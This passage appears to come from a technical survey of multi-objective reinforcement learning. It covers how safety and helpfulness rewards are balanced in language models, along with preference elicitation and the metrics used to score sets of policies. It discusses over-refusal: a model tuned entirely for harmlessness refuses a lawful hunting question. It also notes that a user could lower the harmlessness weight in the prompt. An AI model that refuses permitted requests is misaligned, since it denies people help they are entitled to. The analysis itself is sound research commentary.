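The results for safety are less clear. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge and giving priority to harmlessness, compared the method's answers with those of two other methods on four models. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the method won all eight comparisons, taking 53% to 77% of the verdicts. But the published percentages are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests 166 verdicts per comparison and a standard error of about four points. Only four of the eight wins are clearly more than chance. With a weight of 0.2, the method lost at least three comparisons.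 It seems to help most when a developer puts helpfulness first and wants to lose as little safety as possible.

Chen and colleagues also prove that their method can converge only to points where the ordinary weighted loss would also stop improving. Its advantage must therefore come from the path it takes during training or the point where it stops, not from a different definition of the best trade-off.

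### One model that takes the weights as input

A preference-conditioned language model can receive the weights on its objectives as ordinary text. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each request. Their method, MAESTRO, draws the weights **w** at random during training and rewards the answer with **w** · **r**, the weighted sum of its scores.

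The difficulty is which weights to practise on. Concentrating on balanced weights worked best of three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness, and worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore changes the distribution as training proceeds:

maximise over π the minimum over α of E[**w** · **r**(x, y)], with **w** drawn from Dir(α)

The Dirichlet distribution, Dir(α), produces random weights that add up to 1, and α controls which weights are common. In each round, the program first adjusts α so that weights at which the model scores badly become more common, then trains the model with weights drawn from the new distribution.

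The table shows harmlessness and helpfulness results on BeaverTails, a set of safety-related requests. The last column gives each method's weighted score at the weighting where it performed worst.

| Method | Models to keep | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one run per weighting | 11 | 101.9 | – | – |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
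| Bone Soups (averages models trained on mixed rewards) | 2 | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context (target scores in the prompt) | 1 | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea (weights built into the network) | 1 | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

In plots of the fronts, MAESTRO also matched or beat the eleven separately trained models. When Lee and colleagues scored the same answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply, probably because it had learned quirks of the original reward models.

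This is good evidence that one model can cover many trade-offs with little computation, but the experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, and answers of at most 128 tokens. The outcome also depends on the set-up. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt an earlier method that puts weights in the prompt, its answers hardly changed with the weights, although its inventors had reported a wide front with a larger model and longer training. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) reports a clear shift with another method, whose answers became more detailed as the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

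Lee and colleagues show how the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness change a model's answer when it is asked which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Hunting for fun is legal in many places, so the refusal protects nobody, but the reward model for harmlessness evidently scores refusals highly.

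### Can training improve both objectives?

A Pareto front depends on the model, data set and training method used to produce it. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that other methods only choose compromises along a fixed front, and tries to move the front by changing the data. Its method finds requests that involve only one objective and rewrites them to involve several. When the model was trained on helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness one after another, individual objectives improved by 5% to 12.4%, with the largest gains in harmlessness. Training on all three together improved the overall reward by 4.6% on average.

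The order of training may matter less for safety than researchers had feared. Earlier studies mostly found that further training, even on harmless data, weakened a model's safety. But *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that in agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, safety gains survived later training for helpfulness. The agents still needed their own safety training, because their developers' earlier safety training did not seem to carry over from conversation to complex tasks.

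The 2025 and 2026 experiments on combining rewards described here used models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading laboratories' systems. The scaling problem follows from the arithmetic of GRPO and should affect models of any size. But the size of the trade-offs may well differ in a stronger model, because it can more often find an answer that is both safe and useful.

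### What laboratories have disclosed

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety model on 106,000 requests with answers labelled safe or unsafe. They assigned each general request to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the corresponding model scored the answer, so answers are never compared by a weighted sum of the two scores. The balance between helpfulness and safety depends on how many requests of each kind the developers include, and on a safety request these scores don't penalise a needless refusal. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), these rewards are used only in the last stage of training, alongside rule-based rewards for reasoning.

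*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) summarises published work from three other Chinese developers. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 combines automatic checks of answers with reward models, and adds an explicitly weighted length reward. Alibaba's QwQ uses automatic checks for mathematics and code, and reward models at other stages. GLM-4.5V uses a single reward system for many kinds of task.

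All four models date from 2025, so their documents are weak evidence of how laboratories combine rewards in their current systems. To judge how a developer trades off objectives, an outsider would need to know which rewards it uses, how it rescales and weights them, and how the model scores on each objective separately. A single overall score could hide a failure like the one in the translation experiment.

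### Who should set the trade-off

Rame and colleagues argue that no single model can suit everyone, so people should choose the trade-off after training, as Hayes and colleagues recommend for the reservoir. The same argument applies to operators, the businesses that build services on a model. A pharmacists' reference service may need frank information about overdoses that a children's homework helper should withhold, and an adjustable model could serve both without retraining.

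One objection to adjustable weights is that the person who sets them may not be the one who gets hurt. Lee and colleagues illustrate their 80% harmless setting with a request for bomb-making instructions, but someone could write 0% in the same prompt. Dai and colleagues warned that their published data could be used to train a model with the objectives reversed. Chen and colleagues released only the models that passed their own safety tests. A front that runs from harmless to helpful will usually include models that no responsible developer would release.

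Much of the disagreement comes from treating harmlessness as one objective. If a single score covers both hunting advice and bomb instructions, a user who asks for less caution about hunting also gets more help with bombs. A developer could score the gravest harms separately, apply a fixed standard to them at every setting, and let users adjust the rest, including tone, detail and caution about lawful risks. This would resemble the safer design for the self-driving car, which always limits collision risk and allows other priorities to be adjusted within that limit.

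Multiplying the safety score by the helpfulness score could help to enforce such a standard. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) does this with a reward model that takes the desired safety rules as an input. An answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is, whereas in a weighted sum enough helpfulness can make up for any harm. But a user who can rewrite the safety rules can also change which answers get a 0, so the developer would have to prevent users from changing the rules on grave harms. Dai and colleagues also recommend checks before and after the model answers, which could stay in place whatever weights the user enters.

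Fixed standards can also be too broad, in which case the model refuses lawful requests at every setting and users cannot change this. The configurable model's gains often came from fewer needless refusals, with safety about the same or slightly lower. A slight fall in safety may be acceptable if it means blunter advice about hunting, but not if it includes one more usable recipe for a bomb. Developers should therefore report grave harms separately and test for them at the most permissive setting a user can choose.

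## Finding out what people want: eliciting preferences over objectives

After engineers compute a set of policies, or one policy that takes weights as input, somebody has to choose a trade-off between the objectives. Preference elicitation means finding out which trade-off users want. Engineers can ask for the weights directly, ask people to compare or rank results, infer preferences from past decisions, or ask questions while the program is still learning.

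### Asking for weights

The quickest method is to ask the council how much weight it puts on water. If it says 0.6, then with the scores in the reservoir example, one more point of water is worth one and a half points of flood safety. Few councillors could say whether they agree, and the question gets harder with more objectives. A small error can also change the outcome. At 0.59 the best policy is A, which scores (4, 6) for water and flood safety, while at 0.61 it is B, which scores (6, 3).

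Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, argue that people find it easier to compare two solutions than to state weights, and that each choice still gives information about the weights. Rating one result at a time has similar drawbacks to stating weights. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, point out that nobody naturally says they like a film "0.4 much", and that such ratings shift with a person's mood and the weather. Comparisons are typically more consistent over time.

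### Two answers that settle the choice

Suppose the council's utility is a weighted sum, but it doesn't know its weight w on water. An engineer first asks whether it prefers B or A. If it prefers B, then

6w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 6(1 − w), so w > 0.6.

The engineer then asks about B and C, which scores (7, 0). If the council prefers B again, then

6w + 3(1 − w) > 7w, so w < 0.75.

B is the best policy for every weight between 0.6 and 0.75, so the engineer can stop without finding the exact weight.

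The order of the questions affects how many the engineer needs to ask. If the engineer first asks about A and B and the council prefers A, one question is enough, because A is best at every weight below 0.6. If all weights are equally likely beforehand, starting with A and B takes 1.4 questions on average. Starting with B and C takes 1.75, and starting with A and C always takes two.

According to Defresne and colleagues, most methods for problems with huge numbers of solutions, such as planning delivery routes, use each answer to rule out some of the possible weights. They stop asking questions when all the remaining weights lead to the same solution. These methods assume every answer is correct. If the council says it prefers A to B and C to B, the weight must be both below 0.6 and above 0.75, so no weight is left.

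Assuming a weighted sum can also cause a less visible error. A council that judges each option by the weaker of its two scores prefers A to B. The engineer then stops and recommends A, so the council never sees D, which scores (5, 4.4) and would have been its favorite. If the engineer had also asked about D and A, the council would have chosen D, which requires a weight above about 0.615 and contradicts the first answer. The engineer couldn't tell from these two answers whether the council had made a mistake or had a different kind of utility function. Repeating the questions would help, because a real preference would recur and a mistake probably would not.

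### Allowing for mistakes

Some methods tolerate wrong answers better by treating each answer as evidence. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) keeps a probability distribution over the utility function's possible parameters and updates it after every comparison. *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) does the same with a sample of possible weights, and allows for a 5% chance that any given answer is wrong.

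In the reservoir example, suppose that all weights are equally likely at first and that the council prefers B in both comparisons. With a 5% error rate, the probability of being the best of the three options A, B and C is 77% for B, 16% for A and 7% for C. If the council gives the same two answers again, the probability for B rises to 98.5%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a council that remembers its first answers may repeat them.

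People are also more likely to make mistakes when two options are nearly equal, which is when a mistake loses the least utility. Defresne and colleagues model this with the same formula that reward models for language models use, in which the probability of choosing an option depends on how much more utility it has than the other. If the council's weight on water is 0.62, B's utility is only 0.1 higher than A's, and the council picks B 52% of the time. At a weight of 0.74, the difference is 0.7, and the council picks B 67% of the time.

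To choose its questions, their method keeps several estimates of the weights and a pool of precomputed solutions. It sorts the pool into groups of similar solutions and picks two groups at random. It then takes one solution from each group, either one that scores well on average or one on which the estimates disagree. Using two groups avoids asking people to choose between near-duplicates. Computing the solutions in advance means the user doesn't have to wait while a program solves a hard planning problem for every question.

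### Utility functions of any shape

Zintgraf and colleagues drop the assumption of a weighted sum and model the utility function with a *Gaussian process*. For every value vector, this gives a normal distribution for the utility that the user attaches to it. The mean is the best estimate, and the standard deviation shows how uncertain it is. Before any questions, the correlation between the utilities of two vectors **v** and **v′** is

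exp(−‖**v** − **v′**‖² / 2φ)

where ‖**v** − **v′**‖ is the distance between them and φ determines how far the influence of an answer reaches. With φ = 5, the correlation is 0.70 between A and D but only 0.01 between A and C. If the council turns out to like A, the estimate for D rises too, while the estimate for C hardly changes.

The model assumes that people compare utilities with some random error. If the error for each option has standard deviation s, the probability that the user prefers **v**₁ to **v**₂ is

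Φ( (u(**v**₁) − u(**v**₂)) / (s√2) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A lead of one s gives 76%. After each answer, the program updates the distributions with Bayes' rule, using an approximation because the exact calculation has no closed form.

The program then shows the user the policy with the highest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it might beat the best one so far, counting worse outcomes as zero. Suppose the best policy so far has a utility of 5. A policy with an estimated utility of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11. One with an estimate of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2 has an expected improvement of 0.57. The program shows the user the second policy because it could be much better than the best so far, even though it is probably worse.

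More of any objective should never lower utility, and the program can use this to ask fewer questions. Zintgraf and colleagues start with the guess that all objectives count equally and drop it after five questions. They also add comparisons that nobody has to answer, between each policy and two imaginary policies, one with the best score on every objective and one with the worst. For the reservoir, these would be (7, 6) and (4, 0). In simulations, this combination worked best, while keeping the initial guess for longer eventually made the results worse.

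Gaussian processes of this kind also assume that utility changes smoothly, which is risky when safety is involved. Suppose a council insists on an average flood safety score of at least 3. If the council says it likes a policy that scores 3, the model would predict that the council likes one that scores 2.9 almost as much. Engineers should therefore ask about firm limits directly, remove the policies that break them, and use comparisons for the rest.

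### Ranking, and tests with people

Ranking can provide more information than a series of pairwise comparisons. In the usual pairwise method, the winner of each comparison is compared with a new option. If a user prefers A to D and then A to B, these answers don't show whether the user prefers D or B. When users instead insert each new option into a ranked list, their answers show the whole order. Zintgraf and colleagues compared these methods on 100 simulated users with five objectives. Ranking generally led to the best policies and pairwise comparison to the worst, especially when the answers were very noisy.

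They then tested the methods on 50 people recruited online, who compared job offers by salary, days of working from home and length of probation. In the one minute allowed for each method, participants answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 questions in which they ranked offers or sorted them into groups. All the methods found about equally good offers, so ranking did not have the advantage it had in the simulations. Participants most often named ranking as their favourite, although more of them felt that the program had understood them when they compared pairs.

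Each participant acted out a written description of someone else's preferences instead of expressing their own, so that the researchers could score the results. The study therefore shows that people can apply a stated trade-off in a hurry, but not that the program can identify what people actually want.

The third test was closer to real use. Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam had to choose traffic-control settings for one of its busiest areas. The researchers had simulated 256 settings during rush hour and scored each on eleven objectives, covering delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic. Of these settings, 75 were undominated. Each expert stopped when satisfied.

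| | Expert 1 (pairs first) | Expert 2 (ranking first) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, pairs | 22 | 20 |
| Questions, ranking | 8 | 12 |
| Time, pairs | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Time, ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking and found the tool useful. Encouragingly, they reached a decision on eleven objectives within minutes, after seeing fewer than a third of the settings. But each was slower with whichever method came first, so the times don't show which method is faster. The experts chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when comparing pairs, so at least one expert's choice depended on the method. Nobody knows which choice was closer to that expert's real preference.

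### What the order of outcomes can settle

Sometimes it is enough to know which outcomes are worse than others. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, shows how to turn a problem with unknown rewards into one with several objectives. Suppose everyone agrees that a day of flooding is worse than a day of water shortage, which is worse than a normal day, but nobody can say by how much. These are invented results for one year:

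| Policy | Flood days | Shortage days | Normal days |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 10 | 353 |
| Q | 3 | 12 | 350 |
| R | 1 | 40 | 324 |

For each kind of day, Weng's method counts the days that are at least as good. P has 363 days without a flood and 353 normal days, while Q has 362 and 350. P has more of both, so it is better whatever numbers one assigns to floods and shortages. R has 364 and 324, so neither P nor R dominates the other. To choose between them, the council needs to decide whether turning one flood day into a shortage day is worth turning 29 normal days into shortage days.

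An engineer also has to decide whether to show people average results, which suit SER, or individual years, which suit ESR. Weng warns that counting how often one policy's year beats another's can produce a circular ranking. Suppose every year under policy X is worth 3. Under Y, a year is worth 4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 1, and under Z it is worth 5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 2. Y then beats X 60% of the time, X beats Z 60% of the time, and Z beats Y 64% of the time. This can happen because each comparison ignores the size of the difference. Fitting a utility function to people's answers and averaging utility over years avoids the problem, and here it puts Z first with an average of 3.2.

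### Learning from past choices

Engineers can avoid asking questions if they have records of a person's earlier decisions. *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (2022) presents a method that needs only the option the person chose in each earlier problem. Ordered weighted averaging sorts an option's scores and weights each score by its rank, such as lowest, rather than by its objective.

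This can explain choices that no ordinary weighted sum can. If v is the weight on the lower score, D is worth 4.4v + 5(1 − v) and A is worth 4v + 6(1 − v). If the council once chose D from the four policies, v must be above about 0.71. The scores must be on comparable scales, because otherwise "the lower score" means little.

The method did particularly well on simulated records from an inconsistent decision-maker. The paper leaves testing on real records to future research, and notes that this would be difficult because nobody can determine a person's "true" preference.

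Past choices can also mislead because they reflect circumstances as well as preferences. A dam operator may have kept the lake low for years because a gate was broken. A program without data on the gate would infer that the operator cared a great deal about preventing floods. Weng similarly objects that learning a reward from expert demonstrations usually requires assuming that the expert acts optimally. People often don't, and the program may then treat a bad habit as a preference. Records of past choices are most useful for initial estimates that the users can correct.

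### Asking while the program learns

If a program asks questions during learning, it can concentrate on policies that the user might want. Researchers have mostly studied this with *bandits*, problems in which a program repeatedly chooses among a few actions with unknown average rewards and there are no states to track. Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowe (2017) proposed a method for weighted sums. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, extended it to other utility functions. Their algorithm, GUTS, repeats these steps:

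1. Draw a plausible average reward vector for every action from the results so far, and discard the dominated ones.
2. Draw two plausible utility functions from the Gaussian process, and find the best action under each.
3. If the two actions differ and their records are significantly different, ask the user to compare them.
4. Take the action that is best under the first function, and record the reward.

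The user gets a question only when the answer could affect the choice, so questions become rarer as the program learns. In one test, utility was proportional to the product of two rewards. The best action had average rewards of (0.4, 0.4), while two others had (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). Like D, the best action is not optimal for any weighted sum of the rewards. GUTS learned to choose it, while the 2017 method kept losing utility.

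On 30 random problems with two objectives and 20 actions, GUTS lost only 5.8% more utility over 1,500 steps than a program given the utility function. Making GUTS wait at least 20 steps between questions more than halved the number of questions, but its losses after 500 steps were then 38.8% higher than that program's. All the users were simulated. GUTS coped with errors of up to 10% of the highest utility, but at 20% a series of wrong answers could make it suddenly favour a worse action.

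Reymond and colleagues studied when a program should ask people about their preferences. The program had a fixed number of questions and a fixed number of trials, after which it had to identify the best action.

| When the program asked | Best action found |
|---|---|
| Before all trials | 72.7% |
| After all trials | 67.8% |
| At regular intervals | 75.1% |
| Never, because it knew the weights | 83.3% |

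Asking at the end did worst because the program had spread its trials over actions that the user would never have chosen. On a separate set of 30 problems, a planning method that simulated the consequences of asking now or later did better than asking at regular intervals (78.4% against 74.5%), but it had to simulate 100,000 futures for each decision.

These users were also simulated, and their utility was always a weighted sum of two objectives. This probably makes asking first look better than it would in practice. Before any trials, the program can only ask about made-up results, which Reymond and colleagues concede are unrealistic. This doesn't affect simulated users, but Zintgraf and colleagues warn that showing people unattainable results can bias them and raise false hopes. With a real council, it would be safer to run some simulations before asking the first question.

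Users may also volunteer information. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) uses requests such as "cheap and clean hotel" to learn which objectives matter to a person. This separates learning about the user from learning about the hotels. A user who makes such a request states their priorities but not how much more they would pay for a cleaner room, so a program may still need to ask them to compare options.

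### Giving the rater the weights

So far, the program could measure every objective and needed only the trade-off. Sometimes the scores themselves are missing, because no instrument measures how comfortable a ride is. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn them from comparisons. They give the rater a set of weights **w** and two short recordings of behaviour, and ask which is better under those weights. If **R**₁ and **R**₂ are the total reward vectors that the model assigns to the recordings, it predicts that the rater will choose the second with probability

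σ(**w** · (**R**₂ − **R**₁))

where σ is again the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If A and B were the recordings, a rater with a weight of 0.7 on water would choose B 62% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.5 would do so 38% of the time. By repeating the question with different weights, the program can work out the separate scores. It then trains a preference-conditioned policy on them.

The drawback is that raters have to apply numerical weights, which comparisons were meant to spare them. The question is natural only when all the weight is on one objective, because the rater can then just say which ride was more comfortable. Mu and colleagues prove that such single-objective comparisons are enough in principle to identify the whole Pareto front, including policies like D. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* also deals with preferences over several objectives, such as comfort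 and low energy use when technicians adjust robotic aids, and uses a separate comparison for each objective.

Mu and colleagues replaced the rater with a script that calculated its answers from the true rewards and never made a mistake. In each round, it compared 300 pairs of recordings under ten sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers. A person working at the speed of the participants who compared job offers would need more than three hours per round.

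In simulations of an energy store and a highway, policies trained on the learned scores had higher average utility than policies trained on the true rewards. A script answered the comparisons using the true rewards, so its answers could contain no extra information about what people want. Mu and colleagues suggest that comparisons guide learning more flexibly, but the learned scores were probably just easier to train on. On the highway, the policy trained on the true rewards improved at first, then got much worse before slowly recovering.

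### Letting people say that they can't compare

Someone comparing a flooded town with a lost harvest may not be able to say which is worse. Most methods discard such answers or treat them as ties. In the reservoir example, a tie between A and B would mean that the weight on water is exactly 0.6, but the council's indecision doesn't justify such a precise conclusion. An engineer can test whether the council considers A and B equally good or can't compare them by asking again with a little more water under A. If the council considered them equally good, it should now prefer A, but if it can't compare them, it will probably still be undecided.

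In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) accept "incomparable" as a separate answer to a comparison of two options. Let δ be the first option's utility on each objective minus the second's, and d the number of objectives. Each of the four possible answers gets a score h, and its probability is eʰ divided by the sum of eʰ over all four. The table shows the result for δ = (2, −3) with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.

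| Answer | Score h | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 | −0.5 | 1.6% |
| The second is better | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 | 0.5 | 4.3% |
| They are equally good | α | 0.5 | 4.3% |
| They are incomparable | γ√d · std(δ) + β | 3.54 | 89.8% |

The standard deviation, std(δ), is large when the objectives disagree. Here it is 2.5, and multiplying by √2 gives 3.54. The parameter γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict, while α and β set the general tendency to answer "equal" and "incomparable".

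The standard deviation measures how much the differences vary, even if they all favour the same option. With γ = 1 and δ = (5, 0.5), the first option is better on both objectives, but the model still gives "incomparable" a probability of 58%. Drago and colleagues show that γ must be below about 0.71 to prevent this with two objectives. With γ = 0.5, the probability falls to 22% for δ = (5, 0.5) and to 60% for δ = (2, −3). With four or more objectives, no value of γ meets all their requirements.

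Fitting the model is also harder than fitting an ordinary comparison model. It involves finding the utilities that minimise the loss, −log of the probability of the answers people gave. This is easiest if the loss is convex, meaning that its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. When somebody answers "incomparable", the loss is 0.11 at both δ = (2, −3) and δ = (−2, 3), since both involve a strong conflict. Halfway between them is (0, 0), where the options are identical and "equal" is the likeliest answer. The loss for "incomparable" there is 1.54, so the loss is not convex.

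Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem. Drago and colleagues prove that no model can have a convex loss for every answer if it makes "equal" the most likely answer for identical options and "incomparable" the most likely for extreme conflicts. A program that improves its estimate step by step may therefore settle on one that reverses the advantages of the two options. Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best fit.

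With two objectives, even if the learned scores fit the answers perfectly, somebody has to label which score represents which objective, because the answers don't show this. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit the answers equally well. This matters for safety because a council can't put more weight on flood safety if no single score represents it. Also asking people directly about each objective would probably solve the problem, but they would have to answer more questions.

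The work is theoretical, with an example in a small simulated world, but Drago and colleagues also summarise experiments with people. In 1992, Tversky and Shafir showed that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict. Dhar found in 1997 that they also do so when the options are about equally attractive, so a refusal to choose doesn't always indicate a conflict. In 2022, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people who could defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. This gives engineers a good reason to let people defer, even if they don't use the model.

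### Answers that depend on the question

All the methods that allow for mistakes treat them as random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the number of answers grows, but the wording of a question can push every answer in the same direction. Suppose the council's real weight on water is 0.55, so A is best, but the engineer describes floods as "98 dry years in 100" and shortages as "ruined farms". If this wording leads the council to choose B over A, and the council also prefers B to C, more questions make the program more confident in the wrong policy. The calculation above gives B a probability of 77% after two answers and 98.5% after four.

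To check whether the wording affects the answer, an engineer can ask the same question in two forms, for example by giving the number of years without a flood in one and the number with a flood in the other. If the answer changes, the council should discuss the choice before the program uses it. The same check applies when a language model asks the questions, since it may word them differently for each person. Engineers should keep the exact wording with each answer.

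Preferences can also change between sessions. Zintgraf and colleagues let users reorder their rankings and kept contradictory answers in the data, because removing them made no significant difference in simulations. A real user may contradict an earlier answer because they have learned something, in which case the later answer should count for more. A council seeing the trade-offs for the first time may not have a settled preference yet, and the questions may help it form one.

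This makes it hard to measure whether elicitation works. A real user's utility function is unknown, unlike a simulated user's, and asking people to act out a written description replaces their own preferences. Researchers could show people the policies that different methods chose for them, side by side and unlabelled, ask which they prefer, and ask again a few weeks later. The two traffic experts could have compared the settings they chose by ranking and by comparing pairs in this way. A council could also make this comparison before it adopts a policy, and include D or another option that no weighted sum would select.

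## Scoring a set of policies

Before a council chooses from a set of policies, someone has to judge how good the set is. The algorithm may have missed the policy the council would prefer, or a preference-conditioned policy may not respond to the weights the council enters. Researchers compare sets using several metrics, which often rank the same sets differently.

### Five metrics on the reservoir

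Let S be the set of policies an algorithm found, F the true Pareto front, and **V**(π) the value vector of policy π. These are the most common metrics:

- *Hypervolume* is the volume of the region between a reference point **r** and the policies' value vectors: HV(S) = volume of the union of the boxes [**r**, **V**(π)] for all π in S. Higher is better.
- *Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies: Sp(S) = Σⱼ Σᵢ (sⱼ(i) − sⱼ(i+1))² / (n − 1), where n is the number of policies and sⱼ(i) is the i-th score in the sorted list for objective j. Lower is better.
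- The *epsilon indicator* is the amount one must add to every score in S so that S matches or beats the whole front: ε(S) = max over **V** in F of min over **V**′ in S of maxᵢ (Vᵢ − V′ᵢ). Lower is better.
- *Expected utility* is what users get on average if each picks their favourite policy from S: EU(S) = E[max over π in S of u(**V**(π))], where the average is over possible utility functions u. Higher is better.
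- *Maximal utility loss* is the most that any user loses by choosing from S instead of F: MUL(S) = max over u of [max over π in F of u(**V**(π)) − max over π in S of u(**V**(π))]. Lower is better.

The last two formulas apply under SER. Under ESR, one would replace u(**V**(π)) with the policy's average utility over single runs.

The four reservoir policies score A (4, 6), B (6, 3), C (7, 0) and D (5, 4.4) on water and flood safety. With the reference point at (0, 0), A covers a rectangle with area 4 × 6 = 24. B adds a strip 2 wide and 3 high, bringing the total area to 30. C adds nothing, because its flood safety is 0. For the two utility metrics, suppose that every council uses a weighted sum and all weights on water are equally likely.

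| Set | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Epsilon | Expected utility | Maximal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 11.5 | 1 | 5.525 | 0 |
| A, C | 24 | 45 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.33 |
| A, B | 30 | 13 | 1 | 5.4 | 1 |
| B, C | 18 | 10 | 3 | 4.625 | 3 |
| A, B, C, D | 31.4 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.525 | 0 |

Dropping B cuts the hypervolume by a fifth but hardly changes expected utility, because only councils with a weight between 0.6 and 0.75 do worse without it, and they lose at most a third of a point. Dropping C leaves the hypervolume at 30, but a council that cares only about water loses a point. So the set of A and B scores higher than the set of A and C on hypervolume but lower on expected utility.

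Adding D raises the hypervolume by 1.4 but leaves expected utility unchanged, because D is never the best policy for a weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues therefore advise against using hypervolume when the utility function is known to be linear. But a council that judges each policy by its weaker score gains 0.4 from D, and expected utility calculated from weighted sums doesn't reflect this gain. The *Performance indicators* page in the documentation for MORL-Baselines, a widely used software library, lists the weighted sum as the default utility function, so an engineer who suspects another kind has to supply it.

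Sparsity is the least reliable of the five measures when used alone. The set of B and C scores better than the set of A, B and C, because removing A also removes the gap next to it. A set of near-duplicates would score even better.

The epsilon indicator is useful in practice because it bounds how much a user can lose. If the weights add up to 1, the loss is never more than ε, and the same holds for a council that judges a policy by its weaker score. For A and B, the bound and the actual maximum loss are both 1, but for A and C, the bound of 2 is far above the actual maximum loss. The bound doesn't apply to a council with a firm flood limit, because a policy that misses the limit by 0.1 may be worthless to it.

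Two further metrics compare the set with the front directly. The *coverage ratio* combines the share of found policies that belong to the correct set with the share of the correct set that the algorithm found. If the correct set is A, B and C, finding D as well lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.86, and finding only A and C lowers it to 0.8. A harmless extra policy therefore lowers the ratio almost as much as a missing one. *Inverted generational distance* measures how far the policies on the true front are from the nearest ones found. The MORL-Baselines documentation describes the distance in the opposite direction, from the policies found to the front. By that measure, a set containing only A would get a perfect score.

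In most real problems, nobody knows the true front, so researchers usually pool the best results from all the methods they are comparing and use those as the reference. If every method missed D, the pooled front also lacks D, so missing it doesn't lower any method's score.

### The choice of reference point

The choice of reference point can determine which policies seem important. In this table, the reference point moves down the flood safety scale while the policies stay the same.

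| Reference point | Hypervolume of A, B, C | Lost without B | Lost without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 37 | 6 | 1 |
| (0, −10) | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| (0, −100) | 730 | 6 | 100 |

A reference point as far away as the last one is not unusual. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MORL-Baselines, suggests setting it by dividing the worst possible reward by 1 − γ. If the worst monthly flood score is −1 and γ is 0.99, this gives −100. C then accounts for 14% of the hypervolume and B for less than 1%, although C floods the town.

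Hypervolume favours the edges of the front when the reference point is distant and the middle when it is close. This explains two criticisms that seem to conflict. Hayes and colleagues object that one extra policy at the edge can raise hypervolume a great deal, while *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* describes hypervolume as biased towards the middle.

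An engineer can use the reference point to build in a safety requirement. If the council insists on an average flood safety of at least 3, setting the reference point just below 3 on that objective means that C adds nothing to the hypervolume. Researchers should publish the reference point they use, because hypervolumes calculated from different points are not comparable.

Hypervolume has advantages. A set that beats another everywhere scores higher, as long as its policies exceed the reference point on every objective. Comparisons also stay the same when the units change, provided the reference point changes with them. Comparisons based on expected utility can change with the units. If the water scores are multiplied by 100 and all weights remain equally likely, C becomes the best policy for 97% of the weights, so leaving out A or B would barely lower a set's expected utility.

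### Utility against volume in the dam experiment

In *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015) proposed expected utility and maximal utility loss as metrics because the usual ones did not measure what users gain. Hayes and colleagues recommend both metrics for the same reason, but Zintgraf and Roijers worked on both papers.

Hayes and colleagues compared hypervolume with expected utility during the evolutionary search on their simulated dam. For expected utility, they assumed weighted-sum utilities with all weights equally likely. For hypervolume, they used the worst result of the whole training run as the reference point. Both metrics levelled off after about 15 of the 30 iterations, but at iteration 7 expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by only 30%. Hayes and colleagues conclude that hypervolume goes up when a set improves but does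 not measure how much users gain.

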